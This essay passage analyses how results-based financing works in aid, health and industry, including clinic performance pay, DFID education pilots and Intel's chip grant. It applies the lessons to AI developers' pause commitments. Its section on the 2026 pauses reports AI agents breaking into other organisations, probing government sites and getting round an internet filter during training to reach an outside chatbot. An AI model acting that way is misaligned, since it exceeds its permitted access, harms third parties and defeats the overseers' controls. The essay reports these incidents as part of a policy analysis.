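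IHME, the institute that had found the gap in Gavi's figures, did the measuring. *Salud Mesoamérica 2015 Initiative* (Mokdad, Colson and colleagues, 2015) reports that, for the baseline, IHME's teams counted 90,000 households, completed 20,225 household interviews and surveyed 479 health facilities. In Mexico and Nicaragua they also tested one-year-olds' blood for measles antibodies. Gavi had objected to surveys because they depend on mothers' memories, and a blood test avoids that problem. It can also reveal that vaccine spoiled in a warm storeroom, which a nurse's tally cannot.

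The first payments depended on a simpler measure, whether clinics had the right supplies. About 18 months after the baseline, surveyors visited a random sample of facilities in each country, looked for the items themselves and read the stock records for the previous three months. A facility counted only if it had everything on the list. The table shows the share of facilities with all the supplies for care before and after birth.

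| | Baseline | 18 months | Target | Passed overall at 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | 48% | 98% | 88% | Yes |
| Panama | 18% | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| Nicaragua | 11% | 77% | 85% | Yes |
| Chiapas | 4% | 46% | 80% | No |
| Belize | 3% | 17% | 85% | No |
| Guatemala | 14% | 11% | 50% | No |

Nicaragua missed this target but passed because it met enough of the others. Honduras, which had no comparable target, also passed. The three that failed did not get their money at 18 months, although most of their failing facilities lacked only one or two items on a list. Chiapas and Guatemala drew up improvement plans and passed a repeat survey nine to 12 months later. Belize did not get a repeat survey because the scheme had invested too little money there.

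The survey also gave governments information they lacked. Chiapas could receive $1.9 million from the first phase. But as the deadline approached, its health ministry could not tell which of its 301 facilities still needed something, according to *Implementing electronic decision-support tools to strengthen healthcare network data-driven decision-making*. After Chiapas failed the first phase, health workers there began checking their stocks regularly.

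It is harder to say how much the payment rule contributed. The 18-month survey covered no comparison areas, and the same clinics were getting new money and technical help. Webinar slides published by The George Institute (2021) cite an unpublished IDB evaluation in Honduras that attributes a 12-point rise in the share of births attended by qualified staff to the initiative, but that is the combined effect of payments, outside measurement and technical assistance. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports that participants described "healthy competition" between countries because of the measurement and the pass-or-fail verdicts, so some of the effect may have come from the verdicts rather than the money. Staff of the IDB and the Carlos Slim Foundation also helped write the 2018 study, so the evaluation was less independent of the scheme than the surveyors were of the governments.

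### What outside surveys cost and what they miss

A government that doesn't control the measurement can still negotiate what the surveyors measure. The IDB negotiated each country's list with its government. For care before and after birth, El Salvador's list had five items and Belize's had 29. If a clinic has a 95% chance of having each item in stock, independently of the others, it has a 77% chance of passing with five items but only a 23% chance with 29. El Salvador's pass and Belize's failure are therefore weak evidence of which country runs its clinics better.

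The lists were also an imperfect measure of the goal, as milestones usually are. Many facilities that reported owning no stethoscope used ones their staff brought to work. In Chiapas and Guatemala, interviewers found facilities where someone had numbered and labelled each item on the list. Labelling is a sensible way to run a storeroom and also a way to prepare for an inspection, but it does nothing for supplies that are not on the list. Later rounds were also to reward the quality of treatment, which surveyors judged from medical records. Clinic staff write those records, so part of the evidence would again come from the recipient, as it did in Gavi's audits.

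Surveys are slow and expensive. The baseline fieldwork ran from March 2011 to August 2013. The 18-month round left out households, so it could not show whether more women used the better-stocked clinics. The next household survey was not due until 2017. In Nicaragua, surveyors had to stop work in one region because of danger, and reached only 40 of the 60 project facilities they had planned to visit. To save money, the repeat survey in Chiapas and Guatemala covered only 30 facilities and only the indicators that affected payment.

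Payment also depends partly on luck when the sample is small enough to be affordable. Suppose the target is 80% and surveyors visit 60 facilities, as they did in most of these countries. A region where 85% of all facilities meet the standard would still fail about 11% of the time, and one where 75% do would pass about 23% of the time.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Surveyors can see an empty shelf, but sometimes only the person who made a mistake knows what went wrong. A pilot who misheard an instruction and climbed to the wrong altitude may be the only one who can explain why. If the regulator can suspend the pilot's licence, they have good reason to keep quiet about the mistake.

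After an airline crash in 1974, investigators found that different parts of the aviation system were not sharing information, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in response, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else to report safety problems. The reports go to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and does not regulate pilots or airlines. NASA removes the names of people and companies, analyses the reports and publishes its findings.

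Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in disciplinary action, and NASA (2021) lists this protection among the system's principles. The FAA may still learn of the event in another way, such as from a radar recording, and open a case. A pilot who filed a report in time can then ask for a waiver of the penalty. The waiver does not change the finding that the pilot broke a rule, as the law firm Shackelford explains in *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*.

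The protection does not cover accidents or crimes such as drug running. NASA forwards reports of those to the responsible agencies with the reporter's identity attached. The waiver also applies only to inadvertent violations by people whom the FAA has not found guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

AOPA notes that pilots often file a report to get the waiver, so the system does offer a reward, but for telling NASA about a problem. Under a results-based grant, by contrast, a clinic that admits a problem may lose money.

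The FAA gets this candour by not using the reports against anybody. If ten mechanics describe the same mistake in an inspection, the FAA can warn the whole industry, but it has to find its own evidence before it can penalise an airline. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, because people choose whether to file one. A rise from 100 reports a month to 150 could mean mistakes have become more common or more people trust the system. If airlines rewarded managers for a low number, staff would probably report less, and the FAA would lose the information.

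A funder can therefore combine a confidential reporting channel with conditional payments, but it can't use the reports to decide whether to pay. Suppose a foundation that grants compute to several AI laboratories lets their staff report failed safeguards to an outside body, which describes the failures to the foundation without naming the laboratory. The foundation could use the reports to write better conditions for next year's grants, but not to withhold part of a laboratory's current grant. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because if only four laboratories run a certain kind of system, people in the field may guess where the failure happened. The FAA's promise also binds only the FAA, and after the dismissals at OpenAI, laboratory staff would probably want protection from their employer as well.

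### Giving clinics the money without the condition

Since the late 2000s, funders have put more than $2.5 billion into performance-based financing of primary health care in low-income countries. These schemes, like the one in Benin, pay clinics for each service they provide. They usually also give clinics their own money to manage, more freedom to spend it and closer supervision, and any of these could improve care even without payment per service. To test this, several trials included a group of clinics that received direct facility financing, which is operating money that isn't tied to results.

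de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, a World Bank report, pooled data from Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Both kinds of funding often improved on business as usual. But performance pay did better than unconditional money only in raising the share of women who gave birth in a health facility. It made no detectable difference to antenatal visits, postnatal care, measles vaccination or the use of contraception. The World Bank had funded many of these schemes, so its staff had little reason to play down the value of the condition.

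The trials did not all test the same thing, because only some gave equal funding to clinics with and without performance pay. In Cameroon, where researchers randomly assigned health facilities to four groups (de Walque, Robyn and colleagues, *The impact of performance‐based financing on the delivery of HIV testing*), funding was equal and the incentives added little. Funding was also equal in Rwanda, but there the incentives improved services. In Zambia and Nigeria, clinics with performance pay received about twice as much money as those without. Zambia's trial divided 30 districts into three groups, which received performance pay, unconditional money or no extra funding (Zeng, Shepard and colleagues, 2018, *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia*).

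*Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care* (Khanna, Loevinsohn and colleagues, 2021) reports on the Nigerian trial, one of the largest. The trial randomly assigned all 52 districts in three states, with more than nine million people, to either performance pay or unconditional funding and followed them for three years. Each clinic in the unconditional group received half the average amount earned by clinics on performance pay in its state. Both groups had the same supervision and the same freedom to spend the money. The table shows coverage before and after, and the estimated effect of adding performance pay.

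| | Performance pay | Unconditional money | Effect of performance pay, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births in a health facility | 48% → 66% | 54% → 62% | +10.1 |
| Modern contraception | 18% → 28% | 16% → 24% | +2.1 |
| At least four antenatal visits | 52% → 55% | 52% → 57% | −2.5 |
| Young children sleeping under bed nets | 47% → 62% | 43% → 62% | −5.6 |
| Third dose of the five-in-one infant vaccine | 48% → 60% | 33% → 52% | −6.0 |

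Only the effect on births in clinics is clearly distinguishable from chance, though the last two effects come close. Twice the money and an incentive to work harder together produced only one clear improvement on these measures. The whole performance-pay programme cost $3.49 per person per year, against $1.74 for the unconditional one.

The payment rates may explain why births responded. In de Walque and colleagues' example from Nigeria, a clinic might receive $12 for a birth, $1.20 for an antenatal visit and $0.80 for a fully immunised child, so one birth would earn as much as 15 immunised children. Khanna and colleagues add that staff may have more influence over births, because they can use antenatal visits to persuade a woman to come back to give birth.

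The ten-point effect is somewhat uncertain. The performance-pay districts started with fewer births in clinics and more vaccinated children, so each group gained most where it had more room to improve. By the end, the share of births in clinics differed by less than four points between the two groups. Clinics in the unconditional group may also have worked harder, hoping to qualify for bonuses later, which would make the condition look less useful than it was.

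### Whether the condition or the cash did the work

Many of these clinics started with almost no operating money. By the end of the Nigerian trial, the two programmes provided about 95% of it. Nurses could not have responded to a bonus without basic equipment for delivering babies. The share of clinics with that equipment rose from 17% to 68% with unconditional money, and from about 18% to 83% with performance pay.

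In the World Bank report, de Walque and colleagues tried to measure how much difference effort could make. They found that health workers in Nigeria and four other African countries carried out only 50% to 60% of the steps that the WHO considers essential in antenatal care. At most a third of the shortfall occurred where the worker had both the knowledge and the equipment. If workers complete 55% of the steps, extra effort alone could recover at most about 15 of the missing 45 percentage points. The rest requires training, drugs and equipment, only some of which a clinic can buy with its own money.

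*Does dosage matter?* (Loha, Somville and colleagues, 2026), a study in Tanzania, is more favourable to performance pay. It compared eight districts that had both performance pay and a simpler direct grant with six that had only the grant. Performance pay improved 36 of 71 outcomes. It did not raise the share of births in clinics, even though clinics earned up to $12.50 for each birth and community health workers earned a bonus for escorting women there. The districts were not randomly assigned. The simpler grant also depended partly on results, so the study compared stronger incentives with weaker ones.

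Clinics on performance pay in Tanzania also received much more money, and Loha and colleagues suggest that the extra money probably mattered most. The results fit that view, since performance pay improved 14 of the 24 outcomes it directly rewarded and 22 of the 47 it did not. If the incentives had caused most of the improvement, the gap between the two groups would probably be wider. Still, staff who try harder to attract patients may also improve care in ways that the scheme does not directly reward.

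The trials suggest that in poor clinics, most of the improvement came from the money, the freedom to spend it, and the supervision. The condition added to the improvement in some places, most often for births, but that gain had to justify the cost of checking. De Walque and colleagues cite an estimate that verification took up to a third of administrative costs. Without the condition, clinics also have less reason to inflate their figures, so their reports may become more useful for planning.

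A funder that drops the condition loses its leverage over a recipient that could do the work but would rather not. The trials provide little evidence about such recipients, because so many of the clinics lacked basic supplies. A university group that wants to study AI safety but has no chips is in a similar position to those clinics, so an unconditional grant of compute may achieve nearly as much as a conditional one. A company that already has 100,000 chips and uses few of them for safety is not held back by a shortage. If a funder gives it 10,000 more without a condition, the company can use them for whatever it was already doing.

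## How the size of the incentive and the will to withhold it matter

A reward has to be large enough for the recipient to care about it. If a company already has 100,000 chips, a conditional offer of 10,000 more may not change its behaviour. But a large reward also makes false reports more profitable, as in the model of the clinic, and a reward of any size is useless if the recipient expects to get it even without meeting the condition.

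The last problem fits easily into the earlier comparison of honest work with idleness. Let *W* again be the reward, *c* the cost of honest effort and *p* the chance that effort succeeds. Suppose everyone reports truthfully, but the funder sometimes pays after a failure, with probability *q*. An agent that works gets the reward if it succeeds and still has a chance *q* of getting it if it fails. An idle agent has that chance *q* without doing anything. Work is the better bargain only if

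*p*(1 − *q*)*W* > *c*.

If a recipient can earn $1 million for work that costs $200,000 and has an 80% chance of success, the work stops being worthwhile once the funder forgives more than 75% of failures. A bigger reward doesn't necessarily help, because it may be harder to withhold. Suppose a donor forgives 20% of failures when $1 million is at stake, but 90% when $4 million is at stake and the money pays a ministry's salaries. Failure then costs the recipient $800,000 on average under the smaller contract, but only $400,000 under the larger one.

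### The Girls' Education Challenge

DFID, the British aid department, launched the Girls' Education Challenge in 2012. It spent £355 million in 18 countries on girls who were out of school or likely to drop out. Clist (2018), in *Payment by results in international development*, counts 37 projects run by non-governmental organisations (NGOs). In 15 of them, part of the payment depended on results, mainly scores in literacy and numeracy tests. DFID paid about 90% of the funding in these projects for inputs and made 10% depend on results, according to *How results-based financing failed to live up to the hype* (Edwards, 2023). An NGO that missed its targets lost money, and one that beat them earned a bonus.

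The NGOs took the 10% seriously. Their staff generally believed that DFID would withhold the money, and one organisation called the condition a "sword hanging over our heads". Head offices worried more than local ones. Clist reports that the projects paid more attention to whether girls were learning, as DFID wanted. DFID had also hoped they would try new methods, but most became more cautious instead.

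Suppose an NGO has £1 million at risk, paid in proportion to the learning gains it achieves. Its usual method will almost certainly reach the target. A new method has a 60% chance of achieving 150% of the target and a 40% chance of achieving only 50%. On average the new method is 10% better for the girls, and the NGO can expect £1.1 million from it. But the NGO also has a 40% chance of losing £500,000, which might force it to close an office. If DFID had paid only for inputs, the NGO could have tried the new method without that risk.

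The other 90% of the money also limited what the NGOs could try. It came with the usual budgets, plans and reports, and some NGOs found that changing a plan took so long that it discouraged them from adapting. Paul Atherton, an education economist at DFID at the time, told Edwards that implementers got "the worst of both worlds", meaning the bureaucracy of ordinary aid and the risk of payment by results. He said DFID had capped the share paid for results at 10% partly to avoid passing the full risk of an untested method to its partners.

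DFID also had to decide what to measure while the programme was already under way. It hired the firm that managed the fund less than two weeks before opening the first and largest round of applications, according to a review summarised in DFID's *Girls’ Education Challenge Fund*. Projects could drop attendance as a paid result in 2014 because it was too hard to measure. Those in fragile areas won exemptions from some rules after raising ethical and security concerns, for instance about control groups. The head of one NGO complained to Edwards that using the same tests for everyone put secondary-school projects at a disadvantage because older pupils improve more slowly. However, the review found that projects' monitoring became more rigorous as a direct result of the condition.

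It is unclear how much the 10% improved learning, because girls were not randomly assigned to treatment and control groups and the NGOs commissioned their own evaluations. Clist had seen those evaluations and judged that they varied in quality.

### The pilots in Ethiopia and Rwanda

At about the same time, DFID ran two education pilots that paid national governments for results and let the governments decide how to achieve them. In Ethiopia, it offered up to £10 million a year for three years. The government earned £50 for each additional boy and £85 for each additional girl who sat the national exam at the end of grade 10, and the same amount again for each additional pupil who passed. In the four least developed regions, the rates were £75 for boys and £100 for girls.

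By the end DFID had paid about £15.6 million, but Tobin, Allsop and colleagues (2015) detected no effect in their *Evaluation of the Pilot Project of Results-Based Aid in the Education Sector*. The numbers of pupils sitting and passing the exam changed, but mostly in line with earlier trends. The government wanted the pilot to cover the whole country, so the evaluators had no untreated regions for comparison. They used the trend before the pilot and non-government schools instead, so they could have missed a small effect.

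The payment formula made it easy to earn money without improving anything. DFID compared each year with the year before, separately for boys and girls and for those who sat the exam and those who passed it, in each of 11 regions. That gave 44 baselines, and an increase over any one of them earned a reward. Suppose the number of girls sitting the exam in a region falls from 1,000 to 900 and returns to 1,000 the next year. The government earns £8,500 for 100 "additional" girls, though the region is back where it started. Ordinary growth in enrolment also earned money.

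Tobin and colleagues put most of the blame on poor communication. When they visited regions during the first two years, few education officials or head teachers had heard of the pilot. The exam was also a poor choice because it graded pupils against each other, so better teaching across the country would not necessarily have raised the pass rate. Clist adds that the pass rate rose in 2014/15, after the exam agency changed its statistical method, and that the rise led to larger payments.

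In Rwanda, DFID paid for additional pupils who sat exams at the end of primary school and at two points in secondary school, and for improvement in teachers' English. It paid £5.44 million out of a possible £9 million. The table uses figures from Clist, Whitty, Holden and colleagues (2015), *Evaluation of Results-Based Aid in Rwandan Education*.

| | 2011 | 2014 | Change | Paid over three years |
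|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils sitting the final primary exam | 154,954 | 157,123 | +1% | £775,940 |
| Pupils sitting the third-year secondary exam | 77,420 | 86,091 | +11% | £1,931,850 |
| Pupils sitting the sixth-year secondary exam | 46,558 | 69,283 | +49% | £1,554,700 |
| Teachers with at least intermediate English | 3.2% (in 2012) | 49% | | £1,178,100 |

The 49% rise came from a decision the government had made before the pilot. Rwanda introduced nine years of free schooling in 2009, and the large group of pupils who entered secondary school that year reached the final exam in 2014. An earlier jump in the number of pupils taking the third-year exam, in 2013, came partly from the same policy. It may also have come partly from an instruction that older pupils without a third-year certificate had to go back and take that exam. The evaluators noted that this instruction would have been gaming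 if the pilot had prompted it, but they found no evidence that it had. They thought the payments might have slightly strengthened a campaign against dropping out, possibly because officials misunderstood how the payments worked.

The improvement in English may not be real. Clist, who led the quantitative work on the Rwandan evaluation, writes that teachers took a different test under different conditions the second time, so the scores could not show progress.

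The payments in both countries were small for a government. DFID listed the cost of its whole Rwandan programme as £97.5 million, so even the maximum reward was less than a tenth of that. Ethiopian officials complained about the small sums and the work needed to earn them. But neither pilot is a good test of whether small payments fail. Head teachers who had not heard of the reward could not respond to it, whatever its size, and both pilots were too short for a government to try something, see whether it worked and adjust.

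Clist reports that the quality of the data declined in both countries. A payment too small to change teaching can therefore still affect the figures, because staff may need only an afternoon to change how they compile a table but years to improve a school.

### What larger payments do

The size of a payment matters relative to what the recipient already has. NGOs in the Girls' Education Challenge worried about losing 10% of a contract, while some governments found Gavi's multimillion-dollar payments too small to change their plans. Gavi's own figures for 2014 to 2016 suggested that its payments had mostly rewarded countries for keeping coverage above 90% rather than pushing others to improve. The governments of Tanzania and Mozambique passed some of their education rewards to local authorities, and Tanzania also passed some to schools. Dijkstra (2023), in *Payment by Results in Aid*, cites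 evaluations in which these rewards had more effect because they made up a larger part of a local budget than of a national one. The same money may therefore be a stronger incentive when paid to people closer to the work.

The clearest case for large payments comes from clinics in the Argentine province of Misiones, where incentives tripled. A World Bank review that Clist quotes calls this the strongest evidence of a lasting effect among the health schemes it covers. But the review also suggests that the clinics may have responded less to the money than to the signal that a particular service was now a priority for the health system. Separating the two effects would require announcing the same priority to other clinics with little or no payment.

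Evidence that larger payments cause more manipulation is weaker than the theory. Most of the evaluations Clist reviewed in *What works for Payment by Results Mechanisms in DFID Programmes* looked for gaming or for neglect of unrewarded work and found none. In Zimbabwe, for example, services that earned no reward did not decline, but the rewarded services hardly improved either, so the result doesn't show what a larger payment would have done. Clist also identifies one contract, for malaria control in Tanzania, that ended after a suspicion of fraud. The problem may have been worst there, but nobody produced a rigorous evaluation of the contract.

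None of these studies varies the size of the payment while measuring both real results and false reports. A good trial would randomly assign clinics to receive, say, $1, $5 or $15 for each birth, give them all the same operating money, and trace a sample of patients from every group. Until then, the claim that higher stakes lead to more gaming rests mainly on theory, Gavi and the English hospital targets. The claim is probably right, but nobody knows at what payment the extra gaming outweighs the extra work.

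Clist recommends that donors choose one of two designs. A "small" scheme adds a modest reward to an ordinary project, uses a simple measure and spends little on verification. A "big" scheme pays a lot over many years, based on an excellent measure, drops most supervision of inputs, and requires a donor able to refuse payment. He argues that schemes between the two do worse than traditional aid, and that the evidence for small schemes is mixed. No donor in his review had tried a big one.

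### Why funders pay anyway

A donor that designs a good contract may still not enforce it. Dijkstra cites a survey of 46 education staff at five aid agencies that use payment by results. Sixty percent said they tended to change indicators that recipients had missed, because it is politically difficult not to pay. Fifty-four percent had experience reducing or ending funding, but the recipient often kept the money because it went to another part of the same project that did not depend on results.

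Part of the reason is that aid officials have to spend their budgets. If an official has £10 million to spend by the end of March and the recipient misses its targets in February, the unspent money may look like bad planning. DFID staff working on family planning in Kenya reported that payment by results fitted badly with pressure to spend more or less at particular times of year. In Rwanda, it was unclear what happened to the money DFID withheld.

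Donors also depend on recipient governments, whose cooperation they need to run other programmes and to show voters at home that aid works. Dijkstra concludes that withholding money is hardest when a donor country is dealing with a recipient country, easier with an NGO, and easiest with a commercial firm. The donor may also be unsure whether the recipient is at fault. After a later results-based education programme began in Ethiopia in 2018, some of the reforms it was meant to pay for came to a halt. A researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Poorly conceived payment-on-results funding threatens to undermine education aid* said it was unclear who would be responsible for missed results and how much money the government would get.

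Many donors avoid having to withhold money by choosing targets that the recipient will almost certainly reach. Nepal's school programme had 84 separate indicators, most of them for procedures and outputs, and only 0.1% of the funding was tied to learning. Edwards cites a 2014 review of the World Bank's main results-based scheme, whose first 35 programmes tied only 8% of their lending to true outcomes. Governments can fairly argue that they should be paid for things they control. But an easy target lets a donor pay without ever having to forgive a failure, and anyone who later reads the accounts will see only a high success rate.

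Some leniency is sensible. Tanzania abolished school fees in 2015, and so many children enrolled that the government struggled to meet its targets for the number of pupils per teacher. A donor that refused to adjust the targets would have punished the government for letting more children into school. But donors in Tanzania, Nepal and Mozambique carried over or reinterpreted so many targets that the incentives lost credibility, according to the evaluation Dijkstra cites.

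Funders have withheld money when they had somewhere else to send it or had made the rules clear from the start. Three governments in the Salud Mesoamérica Initiative did not receive their first payment, and two improved and passed a later survey. Clist finds that separately managed funds, such as the Girls' Education Challenge, made more credible threats than DFID's country offices, which did not want to lose control of unspent money. A donor could therefore name a second recipient in advance. If the measles district misses its target, the money goes to the second district, and the official who withholds it still spends the budget.

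### Intel's chip grant

The United States abandoned most of the milestones in one of its largest industrial grants less than a year after setting them. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded the chip maker Intel up to $7.86 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises domestic semiconductor factories. The money was to be paid in stages as Intel reached project milestones. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion, was short of cash, and had postponed its planned Ohio factory until at least 2030.

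That month the government agreed to put $8.9 billion into Intel for a stake of about 10%, using the $5.7 billion of grant money it had not yet paid and $3.2 billion from a separate programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel reported in a filing with the US securities regulator at the end of August that the amended agreement removed the earlier project milestones and that it had received the $5.7 billion sooner than planned. The company also no longer had to return money or share profits under the terms of the first $2.2 billion.

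Some conditions survived. Intel may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and the agreement still limits certain takeovers and expansion in some countries. The government placed the shares for the military programme in escrow, to be released as Intel receives the programme's money. The government also gained the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority control of its factory business. Keeping majority control is a much simpler condition than meeting a construction schedule, and anyone can tell whether Intel has breached it.

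Unlike a donor that cannot bring itself to withhold aid, the government got shares in return, at $20.47 each when the market price was nearly $25. Intel also said that it had already spent at least $7.87 billion on eligible projects. But the original grant paid for factories, while a shareholder gains when Intel becomes more valuable, whether or not the Ohio factory opens. The government also can no longer hold back the $5.7 billion if Intel delays its factories again.

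### Anthropic's promise to pause

Intel lost a reward if it missed a milestone, whereas an AI developer that promises to pause has to impose a loss on itself. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own precautions. It committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow the precautions. The policy allowed for exceptions in an extreme emergency, such as one caused by a reckless rogue state, and Anthropic reserved the right to revise it.

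That promise became much more expensive to keep. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew roughly tenfold each year, from about $100 million at the end of 2023 to $14 billion by February 2026. Suppose a pause delays such growth by three months. A company at $100 million would have reached about $178 million in that time, so it gives up $78 million in annualized revenue. At $14 billion, it gives up about $11 billion. It may also lose customers and researchers to rivals that did not pause.

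The exceptions widened as the commitments became harder to meet. Version 2, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. In that case, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model under its third safety level, Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider theft that its security had to withstand. It put the rest of that level's safeguards in place.

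Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic would instead publish safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review, and decide case by case whether to go ahead. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 2 allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards only after a rival had reached the threshold, while version 3.0 allows it to continue even if it gets there first.

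Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped, rivals would continue, and the world might get equally dangerous models from less careful companies. Anthropic also found that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially in biology, and that governments had moved slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, advocated the change. He argued that companies knew too little to choose binding conditions wisely and could be held to bad ones. Anthropic still credited the old policy with better safeguards and with leading other developers and state legislators to adopt similar frameworks.

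Some critics accept much of this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he complained that Anthropic had benefited from the promise. He wrote that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that this had helped it recruit and deflect criticism. Earlier, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had rebuked a critic who doubted that the policy stated clearly when the company would pause. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

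An if-then commitment is useful because it decides in advance what a company will do when stopping becomes expensive. If the company can change the commitment for that reason, outsiders should treat it as a statement of present intentions. Anthropic's policy allowed revisions, so the company could change its promise without breaching it, and it announced the change before any model would have required it to stop. It kept the requirement for better safeguards, which cost money but let it go on selling its models, and dropped the requirement that would have made it stop.

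One case cannot show that all such commitments fail. A promise that takes effect only if named rivals make the same one would meet Anthropic's main objection, although the rivals might never sign. A law could bind all of them at once. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the new policy by saying that the company had misjudged how far policy and coordination would have come by 2026. He also said that its more modest commitments were still worth something because outsiders could verify more of them.

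### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work within months of this change. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August, a month after discovering that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

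Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused work again in September, this time stopping nearly all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent that got round an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites.

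Only the pause of 7 August seems to have resulted from a condition written beforehand. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards during development for any model at the critical level, and OpenAI stopped the work that lacked them when it thought Astra might have reached that level. Even so, OpenAI itself decided which controls were enough. In September 2026 it classified Astra as critical and began to release it two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted to a small group.

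The other pauses followed incidents, and neither company appears to have cited a published threshold that required them. They show that a developer will sometimes give up valuable training time without a binding promise, perhaps because it fears another break-in, a lawsuit or a new law. This lends some support to Karnofsky's preference for judgement over fixed rules. But an if-then commitment should stop work before a model does harm, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company. The August pause in training also lasted only two weeks, or about 4% of a year, whereas a pause under Anthropic's 2023 promise would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, however long that took.

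## What results-based financing has achieved

Donors have paid for results often enough for reviewers to pool the evidence, whereas AI companies have paused their work too few times for anyone to average the effects. Dijkstra pooled the evidence on aid in 2023 for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies. Her search of academic databases and donors' websites returned 867 items. She kept 48 that either presented new evidence, with some account of their methods, or reviewed such evidence. She left out forest schemes, vouchers, cash transfers to households, and impact bonds, in which an investor pays first and a donor repays the investor if the project achieves the results.

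Of the 48 sources, 29 are about health, five about education, two about energy and one about water. The others cover government reform or several sectors at once. Even the health evidence is narrower than it looks, because 14 of the studies examine just two programmes, the Salud Mesoamérica Initiative and a Tanzanian scheme that began in 2011. The Tanzanian scheme's good reputation rests on an evaluation that found a significant improvement in only two of eight rewarded services.

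Dijkstra concluded that results-based financing had worked in some cases but that the overall evidence was mixed. The quantitative studies seldom used independently verified data or checked for gaming, and they often left out services that earned no reward. Few considered whether the results were worth the cost.

These gaps make any average effect hard to interpret. Suppose researchers randomly choose which clinics receive performance pay. Births at the paid clinics rise by 5%, and staff there also begin to overstate them by 5%. Nothing changes at the other clinics. Researchers who rely on the clinics' registers will report an effect of about 10%, twice the real one. Random assignment doesn't correct this error, because only the paid clinics have a reason to exaggerate. Pooling ten such trials would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about twice the real effect.

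Neglecting work that the scheme doesn't pay for has a similar effect. If nurses make time for the extra births by treating fewer fevers, a study that counts only births will overstate the overall benefit. Some errors make performance look worse than it is. For example, a clinic under audit may stop recording visits it can't document. But most of the missing checks would probably lower the average.

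Two earlier reviews that Dijkstra summarises disagree about how much study quality matters. Ogundeji and colleagues (2016) examined 96 studies of health schemes, including some in rich countries. About 70% of the measured effects were positive, though very small. Studies with weaker designs were 24 times more likely than randomised trials to find a positive effect. If that figure is an odds ratio, as the method suggests, then, for example, if half of randomised trials found a benefit, 96% of the weaker studies would.

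Duvendack (2022) found no such difference in 81 studies from poorer countries. About a third of the studies had a high risk of bias. She still thought the positive results were probably overstated, partly because so few schemes had independent verification. A better study design would not remove that problem if the clinics supplied the data.

### Health care

*Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions* (Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues, 2021) is the strictest of the health reviews. It was written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and included only studies with a comparison group or with repeated measurements before and after a scheme began. Of the 59 studies that qualified, 23 covered schemes funded by national governments, so the evidence covers more than foreign aid.

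Dijkstra reports that the effects of performance pay depended on what it was compared with. Compared with ordinary care, it may have slightly improved patients' health and the quality of services. More people had HIV tests, but fewer households used bed nets. The review found stronger evidence that clinics had more staff, medicines and working equipment where the scheme rewarded those things. Compared with another intervention, performance pay made little or no difference to health.

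Diaconu and colleagues found few signs that performance pay harmed unrewarded services when compared with ordinary care, but they had low confidence in this finding. A donor choosing between performance pay and a simpler grant would most want to consult the studies that compared performance pay with another intervention, but none of them reported on unintended effects.

A trial in Rwanda avoided several of these weaknesses. In 2005 the government decided to pay health centres for 14 services, on top of their normal budgets. *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda* (Basinga, Gertler and colleagues, 2011) compared 80 centres that started in 2006 with 86 that waited almost two years. To separate the effect of the incentive from that of the extra money, the government raised the waiting centres' budgets by the average amount the others earned. Both groups spent about three-quarters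 of the extra money on staff pay, so better wages alone can't explain a difference between them.

The researchers hired outside firms to interview 2,158 households before and after, instead of taking their results from the centres' registers. The interviewers did not know which group a household belonged to. The table shows what the centres earned for each service, how common the service was at first in the group that got performance pay, and the estimated effect.

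| | Payment | Share at the start | Effect in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth in a health facility | $4.59 | 35% | +8.1 (1.5 to 14.6) |
| Recent preventive visit, child under two | $0.18 | 21% | +11.9 (4.1 to 19.8) |
| Recent preventive visit, child aged two to four | $0.18 | 8% | +11.1 (5.9 to 16.2) |
| Tetanus vaccine during a prenatal visit | $0.46 | 71% | +5.1 (−0.2 to 10.3) |
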